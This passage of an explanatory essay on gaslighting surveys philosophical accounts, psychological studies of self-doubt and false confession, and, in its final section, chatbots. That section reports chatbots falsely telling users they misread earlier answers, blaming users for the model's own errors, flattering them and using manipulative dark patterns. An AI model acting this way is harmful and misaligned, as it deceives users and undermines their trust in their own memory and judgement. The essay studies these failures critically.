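Schoenfield concludes that a person may keep or give up a belief in such cases, and that deferring to doubt happens to people rather than being a choice they make by deliberating. This suggests that the student makes no mistake in reasoning either way, and that a gaslighter succeeds by changing what she is willing to rely on. Once she stops relying on her statistical ability, careful thought will only confirm her doubt.

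Schoenfield also uses the example of a robot on Mars to suggest why people are prone to such doubts. The robot's designer knows that it will never malfunction. Some Martians tell the robot that machines like it tend to break down there, and show it a convincing record of past failures. The designer would want the robot to ignore this evidence. If she suspected that the robot made mistakes when its battery was low, she would want it to distrust the calculations it made then. Similarly, people may have evolved to worry about the kinds of mistakes their ancestors often made, and not about whether the external world exists. Gregory, like the Martians, gives Paula evidence that she is unreliable, but she has no designer who can tell her whether her memory works properly.

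This argument concerns only doubts that ordinary updating can't handle, and ordinary updating can handle many of a gaslighter's claims. Some responses to gaslighting are therefore still better than others. If Paula finds the letter that Gregory said never existed, she has learned something about his honesty and her memory, and it would be a mistake to ignore it.

### Self-deception, despair and confabulation

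Victims often don't weigh the evidence as carefully as the detective or the woman in the worked example. Fine argues that gaslighting typically leads them into self-deception. Fine follows the philosopher Alfred Mele in using the term for reasoning that a wish has biased, usually without the person intending it. The term normally suggests someone who lies to herself and so believes two contradictory things. In Mele's sense, a woman who badly wants her husband to be faithful may treat weak signs of faithfulness as strong, explain away suspicious phone calls and avoid looking for more evidence.

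In gaslighting, someone else prompts the victim's self-deception. Fine combines two earlier ideas: Robert Trivers's "imposed" self-deception, in which other people give someone a motive to deceive herself, and Eric Funkhouser's "baited" self-deception, in which they exploit a motive she already has. An abused wife may adopt her husband's view of things because doing so reduces conflict, and this works best if she really believes it.

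Debra Newell's marriage to the con man John Meehan fits this description well. She had seen his arrest warrants and prison records, and she later said that someone in love listens with the heart and not the head. Fine's other good example comes from Stern. Liz, a senior advertising executive, is in line to run her company's New York office when someone else gets the job. Her new boss keeps her out of important meetings, and she hears that clients have been told she doesn't want to work with them. When she confronts him, he has an explanation for everything and suggests that she may be a little paranoid. Liz desperately wants him to be right, although his story doesn't make sense to her.

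Paula is a less obvious case, since she has no wish to be mad. She does want to keep believing that Gregory loves her, and that might explain an unreasonably low estimate of the chance that he is manipulating her. As the worked example showed, starting with too low an estimate can do a great deal of damage even if she reasons faultlessly from there. But a woman who started with reasonable estimates would also have come to doubt herself. Fine is right that many victims deceive themselves, but showing that a particular woman did so requires evidence of how she handled what she knew, not just the fact that she ended up believing a gaslighter.

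Fine argues that victims can be self-deceived without being to blame for it. Drawing on the philosopher Neil Levy, Fine says that people are responsible for a belief only if they can notice and correct what is biasing it. A gaslighter works on his victim for months and takes away her means of correcting the bias. Fine thinks the self-deception harms her further, because it interferes with her ability to weigh reasons and so with her autonomy.

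Trächtler is more interested in what the doubt is like. She draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's notes, published as *On Certainty*, which contrast philosophers' doubts about the existence of the external world with practical doubts, such as whether you turned off the stove. A philosopher can take up or drop her doubt about the external world at will, and it doesn't affect how she lives. Practical doubts are involuntary and make people hesitate, but they usually concern one particular thing, and a person can settle them by checking. According to Trächtler, a gaslighting victim's doubt is as involuntary as the one about the stove and almost as general as the philosopher's.

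Wittgenstein thought that a person can doubt something only if she takes other things for granted, just as a door can turn only if its hinges stay in place. Someone who doubted whether he had two hands couldn't settle the matter by looking, because he would have just as much reason to doubt his eyes. Ordinary trust in one's memory is one of these hinges. Once Paula loses that trust, she no longer knows what would count as checking, and Trächtler thinks that her doubt then turns into despair.

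People keep such hinges in place partly by agreeing with one another. Wittgenstein imagined people coming into his room and all telling him, with proofs, that he wasn't living in England. He might then begin to doubt what he had been surest of. Trächtler points out that gaslighting can create the same doubt with far fewer people, sometimes with one person whom the victim loves.

Trächtler also takes from Wittgenstein the idea that someone whose basic faculties are attacked should answer "Nonsense!" rather than "I know what I saw." A victim who defends her memory has already accepted that it needs defending. This may be good advice for Nora when Dan raises doubts he has no grounds for, but it would be bad advice for Donna, whose husband has evidence for his doubts about her memory. Memories do fail, and a doctor can investigate doubts about memory, unlike doubts about whether one has a body.

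Trächtler's description therefore fits a victim who has lost nearly all trust in herself better than one who is still working out whom to believe. At the extreme, a woman might decide that all her beliefs are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why she can't rationally end up there. If she believes that she left the painting alone, and knows that she believes it, she can't consistently add that her belief is false. She has to change her mind about the painting or give up the idea that she is always wrong.

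Spear also considers the possibility that victims confabulate, meaning that they sincerely give explanations for which they have no good grounds. A woman who can't account for a missing watch may tell herself that she must have taken it absent-mindedly. Some philosophers call such a faulty process "epistemically innocent" if it benefits the person's knowledge or understanding in a way she couldn't otherwise achieve. Confabulation may, for instance, help her keep a coherent picture of herself. Spear accepts that it can do this for victims of gaslighting but denies that it is innocent in their case. He seems right, because an explanation that makes a victim's beliefs coherent will usually do so by fitting them to the gaslighter's story.

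### Manipulation that works through reason

Philosophers often define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. For example, a shop that plays slow music so that customers will linger isn't giving them a reason to stay. But if a victim of gaslighting can reason well, this definition implies that Gregory isn't manipulating Paula, because he gives her evidence and relies on her to draw the right conclusions from it. Any acceptable theory of manipulation must count what he does as manipulation.

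A defender of the definition could reply that victims only seem to reason well. This is plausible for Debra Newell, if Fine is right about her, and for Pat, whose fear of losing Collier may keep her from looking closely at what he says, but not for a woman who starts with reasonable figures and updates them correctly.

It is more accurate to say that Gregory uses Paula's reason than that he bypasses it by giving it false material to work on. An accountant who correctly adds up forged receipts has used her reason throughout, and the forger needs her to, because careless addition might not produce the total he wants.

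Manipulation doesn't require falsehood either. Delilah's husband tells her truthfully that her memory is failing, but he would have said so and faked the evidence if she had been well. Donna's husband tells her the same thing because it is true, and would have stopped if a doctor had shown him that he was wrong. This suggests defining manipulation partly as choosing evidence for its effect on the victim, whether or not it points to the truth. By this definition, Gregory, Delilah's husband and the carer who steals from the old woman are all manipulators, however well their victims reason. So are the peers in Hill's statistics case, who know that the student is right and tell her otherwise.

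This change to the definition also affects how to protect people. Teaching them to think more carefully can be a good defence when gaslighting bypasses reason, and it may well help someone like Liz notice how much she wants to believe her boss. But if a victim's only source of evidence is a skilled liar, careful thinking will lead her to the conclusions he has prepared, and she would gain more from talking to someone he has never met.

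## What psychological studies have found

Philosophers can work out whether Paula ought to doubt herself, but only research on real people can show whether someone in her position usually does, and whether the cause is trust, fear or something else. No ethics committee would allow an experiment on the whole process, because it would mean making people distrust their own minds for months. Psychologists have instead proposed a theory of how gaslighting works, asked people to describe their experiences, and run short experiments on parts of the process.

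### Learning from surprises

In 2025 Willis Klein, Suzanne Wood and Jennifer Bartz published a theory of gaslighting in *Personality and Social Psychology Review*. Earlier researchers had mostly followed the psychoanalytic tradition of Calef and Weinshel, which scientific psychologists in North America no longer use much, as Klein explains in McGill University's *Researchers delve into how gaslighting works* (2025). The new theory treats gaslighting as a kind of learning.

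It draws on prediction error minimization, a general account of how minds work. On this account, a person constantly predicts what she will see and hear, and when she is wrong, she uses the difference between what she predicted and what she perceived (the prediction error) to improve her picture of the world. For example, if she opens a kitchen drawer expecting forks and finds none, she may infer that someone has moved them, that they are in the dishwasher, or that she forgot to put them away.

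A gaslighter exploits the fact that most surprises have several possible explanations. Neha Popat and Jatin Pandey summarize the process in *Workplace gaslighting*, their 2026 article on organizational research. People depend on those close to them to confirm their view of themselves and the world, so they trust what a partner tells them about both. The partner creates a surprise, for instance by moving something in the house, and suggests that the target has made a mistake. Because she trusts him firmly, she changes her opinion of herself rather than of him. After many repetitions, she believes she has a poor grasp of reality and relies on him to tell her what is real.

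The partner's own behaviour can also cause the surprise. If a gentle man suddenly shouts at his wife, she will want to know why, and he can tell her that she imagined it. Klein says gaslighters are "making use of that surprise to direct the learning" of their targets. If he is right, Dan would do more damage by calling Nora forgetful when she is already puzzled than when she isn't.

A textbook rule for learning from errors illustrates why repetition matters. After each event, the learner moves her estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards what happened. Suppose, using invented figures, that Paula starts 95 percent confident in her memory, counts every surprise that Gregory blames on her as a complete failure, and moves her estimate a tenth of the way each time. After ten surprises her confidence falls to 33 percent, and after twenty to 12 percent. But if she also notices three things she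 remembered correctly after each failure, her confidence never falls below 70 percent. Other people could point out such successes, which gives a gaslighter another reason to isolate her.

In the earlier example about the lamps, the chance that Paula was unreliable never rose above 0.64, because she kept in mind that Gregory might be lying. In Klein's theory, she trusts him too firmly to consider this seriously, so her self-doubt can keep growing. Researchers could test which description is more accurate by following victims over time. If their self-doubt levels off while the accusations continue, that would suggest they never entirely stop suspecting the gaslighter.

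The theory also predicts that an accusation will do more harm if it comes from a trusted person, follows a surprise and blames the target's mind in general, not just tiredness or bad luck. It implies that anyone who trusts the wrong person could become a victim, though Klein allows that a history of trauma, or how a person usually relates to those close to her, may make some difference. Popat and Pandey mention research linking susceptibility to neuroticism and difficulty tolerating uncertainty. Living with a gaslighter could make anyone anxious and uncertain, so this research doesn't refute Klein.

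When the theory appeared, Klein told McGill University that he hoped future research would validate its parts. Until that happens, the evidence for the theory is indirect.

### What victims describe

Some of that evidence comes from an earlier study by Klein, Li and Wood, *A qualitative analysis of gaslighting in romantic relationships* (2023). They used Reddit and Facebook to recruit 65 people who believed a romantic partner had gaslit them, and asked them open-ended questions. Forty-eight were women, and the average age was 29.

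According to Klein's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), all the participants described insults, which often implied that they were out of touch with reality. Their partners were also unpredictable, affectionate one moment and angry or cold the next, and blamed them for things that weren't their fault. Most of the relationships had begun with "love-bombing", unusually intense affection that often came with large gifts and extravagant plans.

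These answers fit the theory well. Intense affection could build trust, unpredictable behaviour could supply the surprises, and insults could explain those surprises. But this isn't an independent test, since Klein presumably had these answers in mind while developing the theory. There was also no comparison group. People who were unhappy with a partner but had never thought of him as a gaslighter might have described the same insults and moods.

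When Klein and his colleagues asked what had helped people recover, the most common answer was spending time with friends, family and other people. Many said their partners had tried to keep them away from others. Participants valued kindness and empathy, and some mentioned exercise, yoga and old hobbies. Exercise doesn't give anyone evidence that her memory is sound, so recovery probably involves more than correcting a false belief. A minority said they had come out of the experience with a clearer sense of who they were and more willingness to stand up for themselves.

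Adair (2025), in *Defining Gaslighting in Gender-Based Violence*, reviewed 97 publications and counted how many mentioned each tactic and effect. Seventy-four mentioned distorting the victim's sense of reality, 58 mentioned denying or dismissing abuse, and 56 mentioned calling her crazy or making her feel that way. Far fewer mentioned isolation (25), long-term repetition (19) or the use of institutions such as the police to threaten her (16). The effects mentioned included self-doubt or lost confidence, in 50 publications, and disrupted memory, in 33. Four publications described victims who protected themselves with tools such as recordings of conversations.

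Adair counted publications, not victims, so the results don't show that gaslighters seldom use threats. Thirty-one of the publications were commentaries or reviews, and an author who repeats someone else's definition adds to the count without having studied anybody. Of the 63 empirical studies, 47 were qualitative and only six were purely quantitative. Adair screened all the publications alone and didn't formally assess their quality, since the purpose was to compare definitions.

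Adair also concludes that women are more likely than men to be victims. Twenty-seven publications described women as more susceptible or more severely affected, while only two focused on men's experiences with violent partners. But Adair searched for gaslighting together with terms such as "violence against women", so the search would probably have produced a similar imbalance even if women gaslit men just as often.

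### Gaslighting at work

Klein's participants, like most of the people Sweet interviewed, already thought of themselves as victims. Researchers can include people who don't see themselves as victims by using a questionnaire that lists specific experiences without calling them gaslighting.

Priyam Kukreja and Jatin Pandey developed a gaslighting questionnaire for employees in *Workplace gaslighting* (2023). They wrote 30 statements based on earlier research, blogs, Instagram posts and tweets, then cut these to 12 with the help of eleven experts and a survey of 205 workers in India. Employees say how often each thing has happened in the past six months, from "never" to "always". Seven statements concern what Kukreja and Pandey call trivialization, for example that a supervisor twisted the employee's words, denied earlier promises or said the employee was "imagining" things. The other five concern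 "affliction", the pain a supervisor causes, such as feeling emotionally drained or becoming one's own worst critic.

Few of these statements have much to do with self-trust. A supervisor who broke his promises and exhausted his staff would get a high score even if none of them doubted their own memory. Kukreja and Pandey see some overlap between gaslighting and bullying, but they don't report comparing scores on their questionnaire with scores on a bullying scale, so it is unclear how much their questionnaire measures beyond bullying.

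They next surveyed 258 Americans in three stages, three days apart, asking first about conflicting demands at work, then about gaslighting, and finally about job satisfaction. People who reported more conflicting demands also reported more gaslighting, with a correlation of 0.37 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Those who reported more gaslighting were less satisfied with their jobs, with a correlation of −0.30.

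Kukreja and Pandey infer that gaslighting reduces job satisfaction, but their design doesn't establish this. The gaslighting questions covered the previous six months, so asking about conflicting demands three days before those questions can't show that the demands came first. Someone who already disliked her job might also remember her supervisor's behaviour as worse than it was.

*Workplace gaslighting* (2025), a Greek survey by Ioannis Moisoglou and colleagues, used a different questionnaire, with five questions on loss of self-trust and six on abuse of power. The 291 employees, recruited through social media, reported abuse of power more often (2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5) than loss of self-trust (2.09). One would expect this if some supervisors try to undermine people and fail.

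However, the two scores had a correlation of 0.81, so the researchers combined them to look for links with mental health. Employees with higher combined scores had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, were less engaged in their work, and did more "quiet quitting", which includes detachment and a lack of initiative. The article's abstract and main text give different figures for anxiety and depression, so the strength of those two links is uncertain. The combined score also can't show whether people were anxious because of what their supervisors did or because they had stopped trusting themselves.

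Moisoglou and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so their study can't show whether the gaslighting or the depression came first. Depression often makes people doubt their abilities, so a depressed employee with a decent supervisor might still report losing trust in herself.

Another difficulty with asking people about gaslighting is that they must answer using the judgement that gaslighting damages. An employee whose boss has convinced her that she is forgetful may report that he is patient and that her memory is bad. Another may sincerely but mistakenly report that her boss made a promise and later denied it. Researchers could check such reports against emails or colleagues' accounts, but these surveys relied entirely on what employees said about themselves and their supervisors.

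Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why are we willing to tolerate manipulation?*, asked 464 Chinese university students in relationships how acceptable they would find ten gaslighting tactics, such as a partner accusing them of lying. The average rating was only 1.81 out of 7, but students with less control in their relationships found the tactics more acceptable (a correlation of −0.44). Students with an excessive attachment to their partners, which the researchers call love addiction, were also more tolerant, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for students' control and their sense of how much they gave to the relationship.

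The result gives some support to Sweet's idea that unequal power matters, but only as an explanation of what people will tolerate. A student may accept her partner's denials to keep the peace and still be sure he is wrong. She may also have lost control of the relationship because she tolerated so much, rather than tolerating so much because she had lost control.

Researchers disagree about what to measure. Adair thinks that dismissing someone's perceptions is gaslighting only if it affects her, for example by making her doubt herself. Popat and Pandey, who reviewed 58 articles, count a supervisor's behaviour as gaslighting if it trivializes someone's work or concerns and could cause harm, regardless of its actual effect. They think that whether the employee comes to doubt herself depends on how large she perceives the power difference between them to be. This power can come from expertise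 or informal networks as well as rank, so an employee could gaslight her boss.

Separating the behaviour from its effect would let researchers study how often gaslighting succeeds and what makes it fail. But Popat and Pandey define the behaviour too broadly. A manager who calls a complaint about the office heating petty may trivialize it and upset the person who made it without casting doubt on her mind. When they distinguish gaslighting from disagreement, they add that it directly questions someone's competence, memory or perception. This should be part of their definition. Their claim about power remains a hypothesis, since the article contains no new data.

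### The forbidden key

Experimenters can avoid many of the problems with surveys, because they know what happened and can choose what to tell people about it. For *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996), the American psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused 75 students of something they hadn't done.

Each student typed letters that another person read aloud. The experimenter warned the student not to touch the ALT key, near the space bar, because this would crash the computer and destroy the data. After a minute the computer crashed, and the experimenter accused the student of hitting the key. None of the students had hit it, and at first they all denied doing so.

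Some students had typed slowly and others fast. The person reading the letters was secretly working with the researchers. She told some students she had seen them hit the key and told the others she hadn't seen what happened. The experimenter then wrote out a confession for each student to sign and said the professor in charge would telephone about it.

Students could sign the confession without believing it, so Kassin and Kiechel also tested what they believed. Outside the room, an assistant posing as the next participant asked each student what had happened. The researchers counted students as believing in their guilt if they said they had hit the wrong key, but not if they said the experimenter had accused them of it. Back in the laboratory, the experimenter asked them to reconstruct how they had done it. Some invented details, such as hitting the key with the side of a hand just after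 a particular letter.

| Typing speed and witness | Signed | Believed they did it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no witness | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast, no witness | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow, false witness | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast, false witness | 100% | 65% | 35% |

In every group, more students signed than came to believe they were guilty. Among those who typed slowly and had no witness against them, a third signed, but none believed they were guilty. The false witness convinced far more students than the fast pace did, but typing fast also made students more likely to believe they were guilty, probably because people who type fast have only a vague memory of where their fingers went.

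The students who believed the accusation weren't necessarily reasoning badly, since it is easy to hit a neighbouring key without noticing and the witness had no obvious reason to lie. But they could believe that a finger had slipped without losing confidence in their memory in general, so in Kirk-Giannini's terms the accusation was a weak challenge to their competence. The experiment shows how false evidence can make someone accept one false claim about herself, which is an early step in what happened to Paula.

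The Dutch psychologist Robert Horselenberg and his colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Individual Differences and False Confessions* (2003), but added a financial penalty for confessing. Of their 34 students, 82 percent signed a confession, 42 percent seemed to believe they were guilty, and 58 percent invented details. More students invented details than seemed to believe the accusation. Some may have been trying to give a helpful answer when someone asked how they had done it, so invented details aren't always a sign of false memory.

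Another limitation of these experiments is that participants can't be sure they didn't press a key by accident. In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (2005), Melissa Russano and colleagues therefore accused students of deliberately sharing answers to a problem they were supposed to solve alone, which innocent students knew they hadn't done. Only 6 percent of the innocent students signed a confession under ordinary questioning, but 43 percent did when the interrogator played down the offence and offered them a deal. Pressure and bargaining can evidently produce false confessions from people who have no reason to doubt their memories, though the researchers measured what students signed and not what they came to believe.

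### Distrust of memory

Police suspects sometimes lose confidence in their memories. Gísli Guðjónsson, a psychologist, and James MacKeith, a psychiatrist, described this in 1982 and called it memory distrust syndrome. People with the syndrome doubt their own recollections so much that they rely on what others tell them. Some suspects already had poor memories, for example because of heavy drinking. Others clearly remembered being innocent at first but lost confidence in that memory under questioning.

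In *The Role of Memory Distrust in Cases of Internalised False Confession* (2014), Guðjónsson and his colleagues later described how distrust of one's own memory can lead to a false confession. The process starts with a trigger such as isolation or intense questioning. The suspect begins to think it plausible that she committed the crime, accepts that she did, and tries to reconstruct how. She may realize that she is innocent only after the pressure has ended. Such suspects often speak tentatively, saying that they "must have" done it.

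These cases show that interrogators can make some people seriously doubt themselves, but not how often this happens. Psychologists learn about such suspects mainly when a confession is disputed, and they hear little about suspects who kept trusting their memories.

Low trust in one's memory may also affect what people say more than what they remember. Saskia van Bergen, Marko Jelicic and Harald Merckelbach studied 142 people in *Are subjective memory problems related to suggestibility, compliance, false memories, and objective memory performance?* (2009). Those who rated their memories poorly were more inclined to go along with others, but no more open to misleading suggestions or prone to false memories. If the same is true of gaslighting, a victim may give way because she doesn't trust her memory enough to argue, even though she still remembers what happened.

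People can lose trust in their memory without anyone contradicting them. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003), Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had one group of healthy volunteers repeatedly operate and check the gas rings of a stove on a computer screen, while another group repeatedly checked light bulbs. Afterwards, both groups remembered their last check of the stove about equally accurately, but the volunteers who had repeatedly checked the stove found the memory less vivid and trusted it less. Adam Radomsky and colleagues found a similar loss of confidence with a real stove in 2006.

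This suggests that a gaslighter's victim may add to her own doubt. Once he has made her anxious about losing things, she may check her purse ten times a day, and each check could leave her less sure of what she saw. If so, she would do better to write down once where she put the brooch than to keep checking.

### Trust, threats and intentions

Kassin and Kiechel's results support Spear's claim that evidence from a believable person can change someone's opinion of herself without any serious threat. The experimenter threatened all the students with the same telephone call, yet far more of them believed they were guilty when a witness spoke against them. The witness was a stranger, so people can accept a single accusation from someone they don't love or depend on. It may be enough that the speaker was in the room and has no apparent motive to lie.

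Close relationships may still make people easier to influence, as Klein's theory predicts. Lorraine Hope and colleagues tested this in *"With a little help from my friends..."* (2008). The two people in each pair watched slightly different films of the same event and then discussed them. When later reporting on the event alone, friends and romantic partners were more likely than strangers to include details that only the other person had seen. This shows that people accept more information from those they are close to, though they may do so without trusting their own memory any less.

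The experiments give less support to Abramson's emphasis on threats, but they hardly tested it. Russano and colleagues found that pressure and bargaining could get innocent students to sign something they knew to be false. A frightened spouse might do the same for years without changing her mind. But fear could also gradually change what someone believes, as it may in Pat's case. A session of an hour or so with a stranger can't show whether this happens.

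None of these experiments compared a liar with someone who was sincerely mistaken. The witness to the forbidden keystroke lied, while the friends and partners in Hope's study honestly reported what they had seen, and both influenced people. Klein describes gaslighters as using surprise deliberately, but his theory requires only that something surprise the target and that a trusted person blame the surprise on the target's mind. The dimming lamps surprise Paula, and Elizabeth blames Paula's mind when she tells her that she imagines things.

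Experiments can show whether a speaker's intentions affect what happens to the victim, but not whether the definition of gaslighting should require a particular intention. For example, finding that sincere and insincere speakers cause the same self-doubt wouldn't prove that both are gaslighting.

### Testing the theories safely

Researchers could test the rival claims about trust and threats with a harmless memory task. Pairs of people would look at pictures of a room and then answer questions about them. The researchers would secretly show each person slightly different pictures, so the two would sometimes sincerely disagree. Half of the participants would do the task with a romantic partner and half with a stranger. In some pairs, one person would also decide how much of a small bonus the other receives, which would give the other a reason to agree.

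Each participant would answer once in front of the other person and once in private, with a reward for accuracy. They would then take a new memory test and say how confident they were in each answer. If Spear is right, the bonus should mainly affect what people say in public, while trust in the other person should also affect their private answers and their confidence on the new test. If threats can undermine self-trust directly, people should lose confidence on the new test even when they think the person who controls the bonus has a poor memory.

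The researchers could add a group in which one person defends answers he knows to be wrong, using the same words a sincere person would. This would show whether deliberate deception makes a difference when the target hears the same words. In real relationships it probably does, because a liar can hide evidence and change his story when the target finds some.

Researchers could study the effects of years of gaslighting, which an hour-long experiment couldn't reveal, by following several thousand new employees through their first two years at work. Every few months, the employees would report how much they respected their supervisor's judgement and how much they feared him. They would also take a short memory test and rate their confidence in their answers. The researchers would look for people whose confidence fell while their accuracy stayed the same. Comparing confidence with accuracy would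 measure self-trust without asking employees to decide whether a supervisor was gaslighting them.

It would be especially informative to study employees who fear a supervisor but think he is a fool. If they lose confidence as fast as those who respect him, Spear is wrong to think that gaslighting always works through trust. If they keep their confidence and only become quieter, that would count against the idea that threats are enough to make people doubt themselves. Other causes, such as overwork, could reduce people's confidence, so the researchers would need to measure these too. They would also have to offer help to anyone who reported abuse, although this might change the outcome they were studying.

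The experiment with pictures would need safeguards as well, because telling people the truth afterwards may not fully restore their confidence. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard found this in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975). They asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them made-up scores. Even after learning that the scores had nothing to do with their answers, students with low scores rated their ability lower than students with high scores did. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how such impressions can outlast the evidence for them. Researchers who make volunteers doubt their memory, even for an hour, should give them this explanation and retest their confidence before they go home.

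## AI systems that talk with very many people

In the studies so far, a partner, a supervisor or an experimenter caused the self-doubt. A chatbot can also tell someone that she has misremembered something. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Even a rare failing could therefore affect many people.

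### A denial from a machine

Suppose Nora asks a chatbot how much notice she has to give her landlord, and it says 30 days. When she asks again that evening in the same conversation, it says 60. She objects, and it replies that it never said 30 and that she must have misread. Dan told her much the same thing about the rent to get out of an argument, but the chatbot's reply may have a purely technical cause. A language model works from the text that the surrounding software passes to it, and in a long conversation the software may have dropped the earlier messages.

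Unlike Paula, Nora can scroll up and read the morning's answer instead of relying on her memory. But she has to think of checking, and she can't check if she was talking to the chatbot aloud and the program kept no transcript.

Nora may not bother if she takes the chatbot for an authority. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In a small number of them, users put its judgement above their own. They mostly treated it as an expert or mentor, though some addressed it as their master. Nora could defer to the chatbot without going that far. It has given her good answers on many subjects, so she has some reason to trust it about tenancy law, and she may also trust it about what she read this morning. Patients make the same mistake when they let a doctor who knows about tests overrule them about whether they are in pain.

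A chatbot's manner can make this more likely. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which human-like voices and expressions of empathy made a system seem more accurate even though it was not.

People also tend to consult a chatbot alone, so nobody else hears what it tells them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the user's other sources of support had collapsed in about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude. Most of the remaining users had friends, family or a therapist but felt their support had gaps. Gregory had to keep visitors out of the house, but some of these users had already lost touch with the people who might have contradicted the chatbot.

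### One error in many conversations

A husband who tells his wife that she is forgetful harms one person. If a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day and in one of every 10,000 wrongly told the user that they had misread something, it would do so 10,000 times a day. These false claims would share a cause, unlike similar remarks from 10,000 husbands.

When many people use the same chatbot, it is harder to get an independent second opinion. Suppose Nora is 90 percent sure that she remembers her tenancy agreement correctly, and that the chatbot contradicts a correct memory 5 percent of the time and a mistaken one 95 percent of the time. One contradiction should lower her confidence to about 32 percent. If she starts a new conversation, gets the same answer and counts it as an independent opinion, her confidence falls to about 2 percent. But the same model is likely to make the same mistake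 again, so the second answer should hardly change her confidence. Asking a neighbour who got his answer from the same chatbot wouldn't help much either, because he would be repeating what it told him, as the housemaid Nancy repeated what Gregory had told her.

A chatbot from a different company is a better check, but its errors may overlap with the first chatbot's because companies train their models on much of the same text. Reading the tenancy agreement itself is better than asking another chatbot.

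The large numbers measure how many people a chatbot could reach, not how deeply it affects any of them. Gaslighting usually takes months, and most of those 10,000 users would hear only one mistaken remark. The people most at risk are those who rely on the same chatbot all day, since they could hear such remarks repeatedly. A company can, however, correct one model for everyone who uses it, which is not possible with abusive husbands.

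### Whether a chatbot can gaslight anyone

Philosophical accounts differ on whether a chatbot can gaslight, mainly because they disagree about intention. Shi and colleagues don't attribute intent to language models, and trace manipulative replies to the way companies design and train the models. If they are right, Abramson's and Stark's accounts exclude chatbots, since both require a gaslighter to have an aim, even an unconscious one. McDonald's excludes them too, because a system without intentions can't deliberately misrepresent anything. Spear's account fits in part. Users trust the chatbot's judgement, and that trust makes its denials dangerous, but Spear also requires someone trying to gain control by deceit.

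Kirk-Giannini's definition requires a speaker who intends to tell the listener something, though it doesn't require manipulation. Apart from the condition about intention, the definition fits Nora's evening rather well. The chatbot's claim that she misread a plain number is false, she takes the chatbot seriously, and the claim, if true, would be some evidence against her competence as a reader. The challenge to her competence is weak because it concerns only one number, but it would be strong if the chatbot told her she kept misreading things.

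Podosky's definition is easier to apply because it concerns what words tend to do to a listener. But he counts unintended cases as gaslighting only if the listener is especially likely to doubt herself because she belongs to a marginalized group. Ruíz's structural approach could also cover chatbots, since a company's choices, training data and commercial interests together shape what users hear.

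A chatbot comes closer to gaslighting than a fast clock that makes someone distrust their sense of time, because it produces statements about the user's memory and understanding, which the user may weigh as they would a person's. It seems reasonable to say that a chatbot can cause the kind of self-doubt that gaslighting causes, but to leave open whether it gaslights anyone until we better understand whether such systems have intentions.

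The case is simpler when a person uses a chatbot to gaslight someone. If Dan secretly set up the household's voice assistant to deny what Nora had told it, he would be the gaslighter on every account of gaslighting, just as Gregory is when he uses a brooch. Language models may be easy to use in this way. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) mentions an earlier finding that models tend to continue gaslighting once a conversation contains some.

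Ordinary users disagree about who is to blame for a manipulative reply. When Shi and colleagues showed 34 people a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When the chatbot invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company.

### Do users come to doubt themselves?

Shi and colleagues studied "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer people towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a hidden button for cancelling a subscription. They interviewed 34 people in their late teens or twenties by video call. Each participant read eleven short scenarios, each with two chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. The interviewer didn't tell them in advance that either reply was manipulative.

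Participants recognized the manipulation in 83 percent of the comparisons by one count in the paper, and in about 7.5 of the 11 scenarios (68 percent) by another. The higher count may include people who noticed it only after the interviewer explained what to look for. According to Shi and colleagues, some of those who missed it thought flattery was normal for a chatbot, others cared only about getting an answer, and a few trusted the system too much or doubted their own judgement.

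The examples mostly show trust in the chatbot rather than self-doubt. One woman, who rated her knowledge of AI at 1 out of 5, read a reply that flattered the user's intelligence. She said she would immediately assume that the AI was right and that she was in the top 1 or 2 percent. She trusted the chatbot too readily, but it raised her opinion of her own mind. One man came closer to self-doubt. He felt that a chatbot's personal question "crossed a line", but he set aside that reaction and wouldn't call the question manipulative. None of the eleven scenarios featured a chatbot that told a user she had misremembered or misunderstood something, so the interviews can't show how people react when one does.

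Noshin and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and more than 140,000 comments from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit, all from the second half of 2025, and sorted users' worries into five groups. One group was about ChatGPT blaming users for its own errors. One user wrote that ChatGPT makes things up with complete confidence and, when he objects, apologizes that he has misunderstood. Another described a long argument in which ChatGPT kept giving wrong information, twisting the user's words, and sending links to a mental health crisis line. ChatGPT's answers changed only after the user showed screenshots to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which agreed that ChatGPT was wrong.

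The crisis links resemble Gregory's remark that two doctors are coming to examine Paula. They may simply have been an automatic response to angry or distressed language, but they still implied to a user who was insisting on a fact that the trouble might be in their own mind.

Noshin and Sultana conclude that such replies led users to doubt themselves. Their quoted examples don't show this very well, because both users were sure that ChatGPT was wrong, and one had gone to some trouble to prove it. A user who believed that she had misunderstood would have little reason to complain on Reddit, so complaints are a poor way to find victims. They also give no estimate of how common this complaint was, although they do for others (about 2.6 percent of the discussion concerned delusions and 1.4 percent addiction). They searched for posts with words related to flattery, which could easily miss people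 whose problem was that the chatbot disagreed with them.

Sharma and colleagues avoid some of these problems by studying conversations from one week in December 2025 instead of people's recollections. To protect privacy, they had language models rate the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones. In a test, over 95 percent of the main model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

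They looked for three ways a conversation could leave users worse off: giving them false beliefs, replacing their values with the chatbot's, or making decisions for them. Severe potential for false belief was the most common, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had actually taken on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent. This is probably an underestimate, because someone who is misled may never say so to the chatbot.

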